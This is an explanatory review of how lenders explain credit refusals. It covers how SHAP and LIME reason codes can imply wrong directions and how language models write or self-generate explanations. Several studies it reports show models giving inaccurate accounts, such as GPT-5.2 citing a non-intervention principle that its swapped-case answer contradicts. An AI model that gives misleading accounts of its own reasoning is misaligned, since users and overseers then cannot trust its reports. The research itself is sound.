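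A lender's duty to explain a refusal comes from two statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) restates that a lender must give specific, principal reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

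Blattner and Spiess (2023) describe the rules in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study of consumer lending written with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation. Lenders may choose their own method for finding the principal reasons, and they don't have to say whether a factor was too high or too low. Regulators discourage them from giving more than four reasons. Some of the official sample reasons imply a direction, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", while others, such as "Length of employment", only name a topic.

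A principal reason is therefore a statement about a decision the lender has already made, and is not legally a promise that changing the named factor will help. "Length of employment" can be an accurate reason even if another year in the job would leave the applicant just as far from approval.

The duty to give reasons has remained in force through several changes in guidance. The CFPB revoked nearly 70 guidance documents in May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. One of them was *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on refusals based on complex algorithms. The revocations did not repeal the statutes or Regulation B. The trade publication National Mortgage Professional reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that a new circular of May 2026 again holds lenders with machine-learning models responsible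 for giving specific, accurate reasons. The CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, but the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not concern the content of notices.

European law is no more specific about direction. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. The explanation must include the "main elements of the decision taken", but a lender could name those elements without saying which way any of them would have to move to change the decision.

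### From attribution scores to reason codes

To produce the notice, lenders first identify the features that most raised the applicant's predicted risk, then translate them into standard phrases called reason codes. One code may cover several related features, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late.

The first step needs a baseline. The regulation's official commentary allows lenders to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. A lender can make either comparison with SHAP by choosing the matching background data. In the U-shaped loan model, credit use is the main reason for refusing the applicant who uses 5% of her limit under either baseline.

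"Credit use" would be an accurate reason to give her. But if the lender's standard phrase is "too much of credit limit in use", it adds a direction that was not in the attribution and is wrong in her case. A lender with only one phrase for each feature will make this mistake whenever the model penalises both high and low values.

### Three failures of a stated reason

A reason can fail as advice in three ways. The applicant may be unable to change the feature, as with age. Changing the feature may have no effect on the score, which can happen with the penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. Or the claim may be reversed, so that the change makes the score worse, as it does for the applicant at 5% who pays off her balance.

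Studies that record only the decision cannot separate the last two failures from a change that lowers the risk by too little for approval.

### Responsiveness scores

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the features in a notice by whether changing them could lead to approval. In one of its examples, SHAP's four reasons for a refusal were past late payments, credit utilisation, age and number of dependents. Changing none of these could have got the person approved, but a change in monthly income or in the number of credit lines could have.

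The responsiveness score of a feature is the probability that a random change to it, within what is possible for the person, reaches the target decision. If $D$ is the lender's decision and $A_j(x)$ is the set of possible changes to feature $j$, the score is

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(D(x + a) = \text{approve} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

The calculation starts with rules about what can change. An applicant cannot change their age directly, a count of late payments must be a whole number, and three more years of account history also make the applicant three years older. These rules define the reachable set, which is every record the person could get by changing that one feature, including any side effects. For discrete features, the program lists the whole set by solving a series of optimisation problems. For continuous features, it draws a random sample from the set. It then runs the model on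 each listed or sampled record and counts the approvals.

For example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused credit. Under the model, she would be approved with two loans or none but refused with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get her approved, so it scores 1. Age has no reachable values, so it scores 0.

The score can be lower than a person's true responsiveness, although Cheon and colleagues describe it as an upper bound because real people face more limits than the program includes. If the 24-year-old can afford to repay only one loan, for example, her score for the number of loans rises from 2/3 to 1, because the only change left to her succeeds. A score of zero is still an upper bound, since removing options cannot create a successful one.

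The score also doesn't show whether the applicant should raise or lower the feature. In the U-shaped model, 87% of levels of credit use lead to approval, so credit use scores about 0.87 for the applicant at 5%. A notice based on responsiveness would correctly name credit use, but she could still respond by using less.

### How often the listed features could lead to approval

Cheon and colleagues used three public lending datasets: 5,842 home-equity credit lines (HELOC), the 1,000 German applicants, and 120,268 borrowers from the Give Me Some Credit competition. They split most features into yes-or-no thresholds so that they could list every reachable record. For each refused person, they took the four features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest and checked whether changing any one of them could get the person approved.

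| Dataset and model | No possible change works | One feature is enough | Only combined changes work | SHAP's four all fail | LIME's four all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| HELOC, boosted trees | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% | 82.3% | 93.2% |
| German, logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| German, boosted trees | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
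| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% | 46.8% | 65.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% | 43.3% | 41.8% |

With random forests included, the share of refused people whom no single feature could help ranged from 7% to 75%. No method of choosing features could have found one that worked for them, so the last two columns partly reflect the model and the constraints. Counting only the people whom a single feature could help isolates the explainer's effect. Among these people, SHAP named at least one useful feature for 55% and LIME for 18% with logistic regression on the HELOC data. With boosted trees on Give Me Some Credit, each did so for about three quarters.

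The German results look worst partly because the researchers allowed changes to only nine of the 36 features. They treated the amount and duration of the loan as fixed, but an applicant can often ask for a smaller loan or a different term. Changing some of the features counted as useless may therefore lead to approval.

Cheon and colleagues also removed every feature they considered unchangeable before taking the top four. For logistic regression on the German data, the share of SHAP lists with no useful feature fell from 100% to 65.1%. On the HELOC data it fell only from 77.3% to 70.3%. So removing features like age isn't enough, because changing many of the features that replace them doesn't lead to approval either.

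Lists based on responsiveness are built to contain only useful features, so people whom no single change could help receive no list. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning applicants who need to change several features together, and telling developers or regulators about applicants who have no way to get approved. A US lender would still owe those applicants a statement of reasons.

### When approval requires a lower income

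A follow-up test by Cheon and colleagues comes closer to measuring direction. They kept the continuous values in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, trained boosted trees, and sampled 500 possible changes per feature for each of 23,459 people refused credit. If 1% of the possible changes worked, 500 samples would miss all of them less than 1% of the time.

One applicant who was using 99% of their available credit was refused. The model would have approved them at 66%, but not at 55%, and then again only below about 50%. Advice to use less credit would therefore have led to approval only at some lower levels of use.

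Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of SHAP's lists, and changing it could lead to approval in 20.6% of those. Sometimes only a lower income would work. One applicant earning 4,100 a month could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. The paper reports a figure of 10.7% for such cases but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all lists naming income or only of those where changing income could lead to approval. The first reading would mean about 5% of all refused applicants, and the second about 1%.

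These claims are not necessarily reversed, because this test recorded only decisions. A higher income might still lower the risk slightly or leave it unchanged.

The researchers then counted features that met three conditions: changing the feature could bring approval, the change kept working beyond some threshold, and the change was in the direction people would expect. Only 6% of SHAP's lists and 6% of LIME's contained such a feature. When the researchers searched for these features directly, they found at least one for 32% of refused people. No method could have given most applicants in this test simple one-feature advice, but SHAP and LIME missed most of the advice that was available.

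### Changing the flagged features in credit-bureau data

Blattner and Spiess measured changes in the risk score itself. They used US credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and 3,000 credit-card applicants whose predicted probability of default was above the 10% cut-off. Five technology companies each used their own tools to name four drivers of every refusal, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

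For each numeric driver, the researchers asked for the direction of its effect. They then moved each driver one standard deviation in the favourable direction, keeping it within the range in the data, and reran the model with these changes. As a benchmark, they did the same with four random features. The complex models in the table are boosted trees and neural networks with hundreds of features. Changes in predicted default are in percentage points.

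| Source of the four features | Complex models: change in predicted default | Complex models: now below cut-off | Logistic regression: change in predicted default | Logistic regression: now below cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values (4 tools) | −4 | 13% | −7 | 9% |
| All SHAP tools (6) | −3 | 11% | −5 | 8% |
| LIME (3 tools) | +1 | 3% | −12 | 16% |
| Random features | 0 | 2% | +1 | 2% |

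Two of the six SHAP tools ranked features by the size of the SHAP value and ignored its sign. A reason for refusal taken from such a ranking can be a feature that counted in the applicant's favour. One of these tools raised predicted default in the logistic regression by 8 points on average.

LIME did best on the logistic regression and worst on the complex models, probably because a straight-line fit describes a nearly linear model well. SHAP's largest values belong to features on which the applicant is far from the baseline, and these are not necessarily the features where an increase of one standard deviation affects the score most.

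The average rise of 1 point for LIME on complex models is an imperfect measure of reversed claims. To make as many changes as possible, the main test flipped every yes-or-no feature among the drivers, even when that was unfavourable, and replaced categories at random. Blattner and Spiess found qualitatively similar results in a second version that skipped unfavourable changes, so the forced flips probably don't explain the whole gap between SHAP and LIME.

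The benchmark may also have been too easy to beat. For the random features, the researchers took the direction from each applicant's SHAP values. If they treated a positive value as a reason to lower the feature, they made the same mistake that misleads the applicant at 5%, so some of the benchmark changes went the wrong way.

Another of their tests shows how a good reason for a refusal can be poor advice for the applicant. For each refused applicant, they found the person with the most similar values on the four named features and checked whether the model would accept that person. With the SHAP tools that used the largest positive values, the complex models accepted only 4% of these neighbours, compared with 33% when the researchers matched people on random features. So the four features identified a group that the models nearly always refuse. Yet changing those features by one standard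 deviation brought only 13% of applicants below the cut-off. Many of the 3,000 applicants were far above it, and in a model with hundreds of features, four rarely have enough influence to make up the difference.

The two studies cover different parts of the problem:

| Failure | Cheon and colleagues | Blattner and Spiess |
|---|---|---|
| The feature cannot be changed | measured, under the researchers' own rules about what can change | not measured in the test of the four drivers |
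| Changing it does nothing | counted together with improvements too small for approval | visible only as an average change near zero |
| Changing it makes the score worse | not measured directly; some approvals required the unexpected direction | visible only as an average rise, partly due to forced flips |

Neither study gives the share of applicants whose risk score would rise if they followed a stated reason. Even if scores fall by 4 points on average, many individuals' scores could rise. A lender could find the share by auditing a sample of its own notices.

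### Errors and discrimination

Lenders can reply that a notice has purposes other than advice. The CFPB says notices help prevent and identify discrimination, and help consumers correct mistakes and improve their credit status. Naming a feature that nobody can change may be very useful for catching discrimination and mistakes. A person who has never missed a payment should want to know that the lender counted late payments against them. Someone who sees age on the list has reason to ask whether the lender used it lawfully.

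This is a good answer to the complaint that notices list unchangeable features. Removing all such features, as a method built only for recourse would do, could hide an error in the applicant's file. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about direction, because direction matters for correcting errors too. Freiesleben and colleagues count a wrong feature value as grounds for reversing a decision if the right value would have led to a different one. Suppose the lender's record is out of date, the applicant at 5% really uses 7% of her limit, and correcting the record would get her approved. If she thinks using more credit counts against her, she will expect the correction to hurt her application and may not ask for it.

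A short list is also an inefficient way to find errors. It names features but may not give the values the lender used, and it doesn't reveal mistakes in features outside the top four. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) find that counterfactual explanations are also inefficient at revealing data errors. They propose letting people try a limited number of their own changes on the model. The applicant at 5% could then enter 3% and 7% and see which one leads to approval.

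Discrimination is harder to detect from a single notice, because unequal treatment often shows only when someone compares many applicants. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes the programmes that financial institutions have run for decades to test for discrimination. As Cooley explains, the 2026 changes to Regulation B remove the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. A notice that names a neutral-looking factor with this effect is now less useful for a claim under that regulation, though a notice can still help to expose direct use of a protected characteristic.

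The same list does not have to explain a refusal and show the applicant how to get approved. When Blattner and Spiess asked companies for both the reasons for refusal and a feasible path to approval within a year, the two answers had little in common. For every model except the logistic regression, the median applicant had one feature in both. For the boosted trees, the suggested paths succeeded for 36% of applicants on average. The most successful tool reached 98%, but its paths required an average of 235 changes per person. A lender could keep the four principal reasons as a record of the decision and separately list any change it has tested on its model, with the direction and the amount. If it found no realistic change that worked, it could say so.

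## Directional claims written by language models

A lender can compute a risk score with one program, explain it with SHAP or LIME, and have a language model turn the attribution scores into a readable paragraph. The language model can miscopy a direction, or correctly copy one that was already wrong. A language model can also make the prediction itself and then explain its own answer. In that case it has no attributions to copy, so its explanation amounts to a prediction of how it would answer if the input changed.

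### A credit explanation with three reversed directions

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the August 2026 audit of written credit explanations, tested a system built on 32,581 loan applications. The system averages the sizes of SHAP and LIME scores, ignoring their signs, and passes the four highest-ranked features to phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. But the prompt still labels each feature as increasing or decreasing risk. It also includes the applicant's details, the predicted risk, and an instruction to write two or three sentences of explanation.

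The auditors examined one output in detail. The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model predicted a 94% probability of default. Phi-2 attributed this to the applicant's age, income and home ownership status, and wrote that the loan's purpose also increased the risk.

| Feature | Attribution | What phi-2 wrote |
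|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | not mentioned |
| Renting | +0.118 | raises risk |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | raises risk |

The text gives the wrong sign for three of its four factors. It also leaves out the loan amount, which makes by far the largest contribution and is an obvious concern because the loan is as big as the borrower's annual income.

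This is a single case, so it does not give an error rate. The auditors acknowledge this and propose scoring several hundred explanations to measure the rate. They used the example applicant supplied with the software rather than one chosen at random.

The case is also a little less clear than it looks, because age was not among the four features in the prompt. Phi-2 made up the direction for age rather than contradicting one in the prompt. The auditors list attributions for six features, so at least one other feature was also missing. Phi-2 therefore contradicted at most two of the directions in the prompt.

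The auditors think phi-2's general associations about credit overrode the prompt. That could explain its claim about the venture purpose, since new businesses are commonly seen as risky. It doesn't explain the claim about income, because a good income lowers risk according to both common belief and the attribution. Phi-2 may instead have presented whichever features it mentioned as reasons for the "high risk" label.

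They also link the failure to unstable signs, such as that of income, which split almost evenly across applicants (53%). But phi-2 wrote about one applicant at a time, so copying each applicant's sign would have produced no errors even if the signs had split evenly.

The audit compared the text with the attributions but did not rerun the credit model with any feature changed. The three errors it found are therefore mismatches between the text and the attributions. The audit did not test whether a higher income would have lowered this applicant's score.

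### Checking the text against the attributions

The auditors propose three automatic checks on every explanation before anyone reads it:

- **Membership:** every feature in the text must be among those supplied in the prompt.
- **Direction:** for every feature in the text, the stated direction must match the sign of its attribution.
- **Coverage:** the text must mention the feature with the largest attribution.

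Phi-2's explanation fails all three checks. It fails the membership check on age; the direction check on age, income and the venture purpose; and the coverage check because it omits the loan amount. The auditors suggest that a lender use a fixed template in place of any text that fails. They describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a text could pass them all and still mislead.

A program can easily compare signs, but it first has to work out which direction a sentence gives. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second language model to extract the features and their signs from the text, then ordinary software to compare them with the SHAP table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a correction step. When the extracted rank, sign or value of a feature doesn't match the table, the system sends the error back to the writer for another attempt.

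The extraction can also fail. *Explingo* (2024) has a language model grade the whole explanation at once. With the original instructions, the grader detected missing feature values but regularly failed to detect missing directions. The developers then used 50 explanations with human grades to tune the instructions. A lender would need a similar set of hand-checked examples to measure how many reversed directions its own checker misses.

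Language models stronger than phi-2 also make errors. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave SHAP values to five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models wrote explanations for 100 people from each of four datasets, all of whom had received unfavourable predictions about credit, employment or education. Certain feature values led the models to make plausible but false statements. These errors were more common for some social groups than for others because the feature values were too. Using a more faithful model removed this difference between groups, which suggests that the choice of language model matters a great deal.

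Their prompts also contained the averages for accepted applicants, which can lead an explanation to imply a direction that didn't come from any SHAP value. One explanation listed a 48-month loan as the main factor against the applicant and gave an average of around 18 months for approved applicants. Most readers would conclude that the applicant should ask for a shorter loan. That may well be right, but the conclusion comes from the comparison with approved applicants, much like the derived trend that Albini and colleagues added to SHAP. Testing it would require shortening the loan in the applicant's record and rerunning the model, because the sign of the SHAP value can't confirm it.

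### Agreement with the prompt

Xue, Wang and Huo (2026) got a much better result in *LLM-Grounded Explainable AI for Supply Chain Risk Early Warning*. They trained a neural network to predict congestion around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. For each square of sea about 11 kilometres wide, the network predicts whether the share of slow-moving ships will rise the next day. GPT-4o-mini then writes a report on a square from its five most unusual features, each labelled "increase risk" or "decrease risk".

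Xue and colleagues compared 500 directions in 100 reports with these labels, and 498 (99.6%) matched. So a language model can copy directions reliably when the prompt gives them as plain labels.

The labels in the prompt reflect correlations between each feature and congestion in the whole dataset, not the network's response in the square concerned. The share of tankers, for instance, gets a direction even though its correlation with rising congestion is only −0.017. If the network responded to a feature in the opposite way in a particular square, the report could match the prompt's label, and so count as consistent, while giving the wrong direction.

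A simple calculation separates the two sources of error. Suppose every claim is either right or reversed. Let $q$ be the share of labels that match the model's response, let $c$ be the share that the writer copies correctly, and let the two kinds of error be independent. The share of written claims that are right about the model is then

$$cq + (1-c)(1-q)$$

The second term covers copying errors that happen to correct a wrong label. With $c = 0.996$ and labels that are right 80% of the time, 79.8% of the written claims are right. If the labels are right half the time, the claims are also right half the time, and better copying would not help.

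The port reports also have a section suggesting changes that would alter the prediction. These suggestions are the closest the reports come to advice, but the 99.6% does not cover them because Xue and colleagues checked only the five feature entries in each report. To check the suggestions, they would have had to apply each change and rerun the network.

### Predicting a forecast with and without prose

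One experiment did rerun the model. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a boosted-tree model that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in earlier weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, they changed the three features with the largest SHAP values and ran the model again. For example, they raised or lowered earlier electricity use by 25%, or shifted the time of year by 13 weeks. Judges then had to predict whether the new forecast would be higher, lower or similar (within 5% of the old one).

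The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the two language models that had written the explanations. No people took part. Both judges saw the feature values and SHAP values in every trial, and in some trials they also saw a written explanation of the original forecast.

The judges were right in 53.3% of 120 trials with SHAP alone and in 57.9% of 240 trials when they also had the written explanation. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The odds ratio was 1.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 2.37, so the experiment can't rule out a modest harm or a substantial benefit.

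Both results are also close to what a judge could score without any information about the week. The correct answer was "higher" for 28 of the 60 weeks, so always answering "higher" would score 46.7%. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that prose adds little because SHAP values already contain the directional information. But SHAP values don't generally show how a model responds to a change, and this experiment can't show whether they helped because it had no trials without them.

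The judges were confident regardless, with an average rating of about 4 out of 5 in both conditions. Two related experiments in the same study suggest some reason to distrust fluent text. In one, the judges estimated the size of the forecast's error, and an explanation of a different week raised their confidence about as much as an explanation of the right one. In the other, Lukassen and colleagues fed the forecasting model distorted inputs. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without a written explanation but only 15% with one. The explanations described the distorted inputs as though they made sense.

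### Asking a model to change its own answer

When a language model makes the prediction itself, a tester can ask it for a counterfactual explanation, which is a changed input that should produce a different answer. The tester then gives the same model the changed input in a new conversation that doesn't include its earlier answer, and checks whether the answer changes.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, and its dataset contained every combination of their values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers asked each model for a prediction on every case, which let them map its entire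 decision boundary.

They called a counterfactual valid if the model's answer changed as promised. For valid ones, they also measured the overshoot, or excess distance:

$$\text{ED} = d(x, x') - d(x, x^*)$$

Here $x$ is the original case, $x'$ is the model's counterfactual and $x^*$ is the nearest case that gets the other answer. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite corners of the dataset. An excess distance of zero means the model found the smallest change that gives the other answer.

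The researchers first asked for any change that would alter the answer, then separately for the smallest one.

| Result | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterfactuals, income data, average of seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Excess distance for o3, income | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Excess distance for o3, house prices | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Excess distance for o3, heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 |
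| Exact smallest change found, all models and datasets | 2.9% | 14.9% |

Without a limit on the change, the counterfactuals almost always worked, but they overshot the boundary by far. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such a change is valid but gives the reader little idea of where the boundary lies or which feature mattered.

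Going to an extreme works here because these models' predicted price rarely or never falls as a house gets bigger. In the U-shaped loan model, the applicant who uses 5% of her credit limit would lower her risk score by using slightly more, but using all of it would raise her score from 0.524 to 0.60.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most of the counterfactuals were no longer valid, though the valid ones were very close to the boundary. Results varied widely among models, and the more capable ones did not do consistently better. The wording of the task doesn't seem to explain the failures, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals on the income data still failed under all 50 rewordings. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole reason either, because o3 always identified the nearest of four cases when asked to do only that.

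In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared distances correctly but often treated the boundary as belonging to some outside model, and it did not predict how it would itself answer. This may help explain its low validity, but instructing it to predict its own answer raised validity on the house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

### Falling short and going the wrong way

A counterfactual can be invalid and still have the right direction. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a patient with a blood pressure of 135, and would predict no disease at 120 or below. If the model gives 128 as its counterfactual, the prediction doesn't change, but the patient is almost halfway to the boundary. If it gives 142, the prediction doesn't change either, and the patient is further from the boundary. Both answers count equally as invalid, although only the second has the wrong direction.

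Mayne and colleagues report that the failed changes were typically too small, as their examples from Llama 3.3 70B show, so the 36.3% doesn't mean that the other 63.7% had the wrong direction. Someone who relied on such an answer would do too little, which is disappointing but less harmful than moving away from the goal.

They did not count how many failures went the wrong way, and they acknowledge that their excess distance covers only valid counterfactuals. They could make this count because they know each model's whole boundary and can compare the distance to it before and after each failed change. In the blood pressure example, the distance falls from 15 to 7 or 8 for the answer of 128, depending on exactly where the switch occurs, and rises to about 22 for the answer of 142. Asking the model for a probability instead of a yes or no would test the direction more directly, since even a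 change that falls short should move the probability.

### Later tests of self-generated counterfactuals

Two studies from September 2026 tested similar explanations on text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make small edits to film reviews and pairs of sentences so that each model would change its own classification. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

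Size helped more clearly here than in the tabular study. One reason may be that changing a single word in a film review, such as "terrible" to "great", can move the review well past the boundary, while the smallest change to a number that crosses the boundary ends just beyond it. All ten models came from two older families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so the result shows the effect of size in those families, not how the newest models perform.

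Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to identify the reasons for its answer before it edited the text. The edits then became smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked as important. However, fewer of them changed the model's answer, so an explanation can look more sensible to people while describing the model less well.

The other study, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), used clinical questions. Six models produced 900 counterfactuals, of which only 228 (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma succeeded about 65% of the time, so the other five models must have averaged around 17%. The most common failure was again a medically reasonable change that did not alter the model's answer. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for income or house prices because this study also rejected counterfactuals that changed the case too much, which made up 26% of the failures.

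No published study appears to have repeated the smallest-change test on complete tables with models released in 2026. The fall from 97% to 36% is evidence about models from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

A self-explanation can be useful even if it doesn't locate the boundary exactly. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well someone who reads an explanation can predict the model's answers to changed inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

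They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Each model answered one case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure of success is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

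$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictors' accuracy, and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the increase is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. They also varied by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes predictions but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

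Some explanations misled every predictor. Among the models with published rates, the share of such cases ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4% and GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, GPT-5.2 chose to make the car swerve.

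These rates don't measure how often explanations reverse a feature's direction. The test asked for a yes-or-no answer after one or two features changed, and many of the explanations may not have given a direction for those features. A prediction can also be wrong because the explanation omits the feature that changed. The figures do suggest that a user who relies on self-explanations will usually gain some accuracy but occasionally become confident in a wrong prediction.

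Much of the gain may not depend on self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for Gemma 3 from 35.0% to 33.2%. In all five families, explanations from another family provided at least 88% of the gain from the model's own. The researchers take the remaining difference as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making. But any competent model that can suggest plausible reasons for the answer can provide most of the benefit.

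### When people make the predictions

All the predictors in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared language-model judges with people. They used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. A judge or participant saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

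Average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language-model judge and 15 for a stronger one. For the 28 human participants, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

The human improvement is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, so a 2-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their data support the rise in confidence far better than the rise in accuracy.

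The participants' notes show how an explanation can do harm. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail leading someone to abandon a correct prediction. In other cases the explanation didn't mention the condition that had changed, so the participant had nothing to reason from.

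On the questions that people also answered, the language-model judge gave the same prediction as the participants only about 60% of the time. That is weak agreement when there are two possible answers, and it is a reason for caution about replacing human readers with language models, as Lukassen and colleagues did in the electricity experiment.

### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

If a model's explanation implies that a change would alter its behaviour, a tester can make the change and check whether it does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). Their system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real user requests. An investigating agent then proposes causes, edits the prompt to test them and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

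In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code that generates random numbers, giving the range as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. The agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error because they suggest the ends of a range. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that an edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved the rate by no more than 15. The gap between the thresholds is sensible because 30 responses give only a rough estimate of the rate. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 13 points. But the gap also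 excludes edits with moderate effects, so accuracy on these claims is probably higher than accuracy on edits in general.

A directional version of this test would have to record the sign as well, because the claims concern only whether the rate changes.

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to train models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models became much better at this, including on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training. Training them to write open explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weak models predict the outcome of an edit but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

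In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about one of the two models. The other model learned to predict that model's behaviour just as well as the model itself did, so they found no sign of privileged access. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations in 2026, but the two results don't directly conflict. Their comparison used explanations from models without special training, many of them much larger, and some of the models could also draw on their earlier reasoning. Both studies suggest that a model's account of itself deserves little more trust than an informed outsider's.

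A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 edits and repeated responses to each, cost $1 to $2 with the most capable investigator and over 90% less with cheaper ones. Most of the effort goes into finding a cause worth testing. The tester can skip that search when an explanation already names a feature and a direction.

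## Studies of how people read attributions

A correct attribution can mislead people about direction only if they read a direction into it. The applicant who uses 5% of her credit limit does this, but she is hypothetical. A few studies have asked real people similar questions, and they suggest that many readers do infer a direction from a signed chart, though they may disagree about which direction a given sign implies.

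### Nine readers of a SHAP chart

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning. The participants looked at a made-up request from "Alex" for a higher credit limit. A neural network with six inputs, trained on real home-equity lending data, had scored him 31 out of 100, and he needed 50 for approval. Higher scores are better, so a negative contribution counts against him.

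Participants saw a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. For each, they answered four questions from that explanation alone and described their reasoning. The questions asked:

- which three features had the biggest impact on Alex's score;
- whether his current value of a feature had helped or hurt the score;
- whether the score would be higher or lower if that feature increased;
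- what he could change to reach 50.

A SHAP chart shows how much impact a feature had and whether it helped or harmed, and people generally read both correctly. Four of the nine also used the size and sign of a bar to decide which way the score would move, and three used the bars to decide what Alex should change, but the chart doesn't show either. Two people did both, so five of the nine used the chart as some kind of advice.

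One participant said of three features with negative contributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Bilodeau and colleagues describe researchers who misread a negative contribution as meaning that more of the feature lowers the score, which would be a reason to reduce it instead. Increasing a low rate of on-time payments is sensible, but if a model penalises heavy borrowing, someone at 95% of their limit who assumed that "negative means too low" would conclude that they should borrow more. Xuan and colleagues don't report how many people followed each rule.

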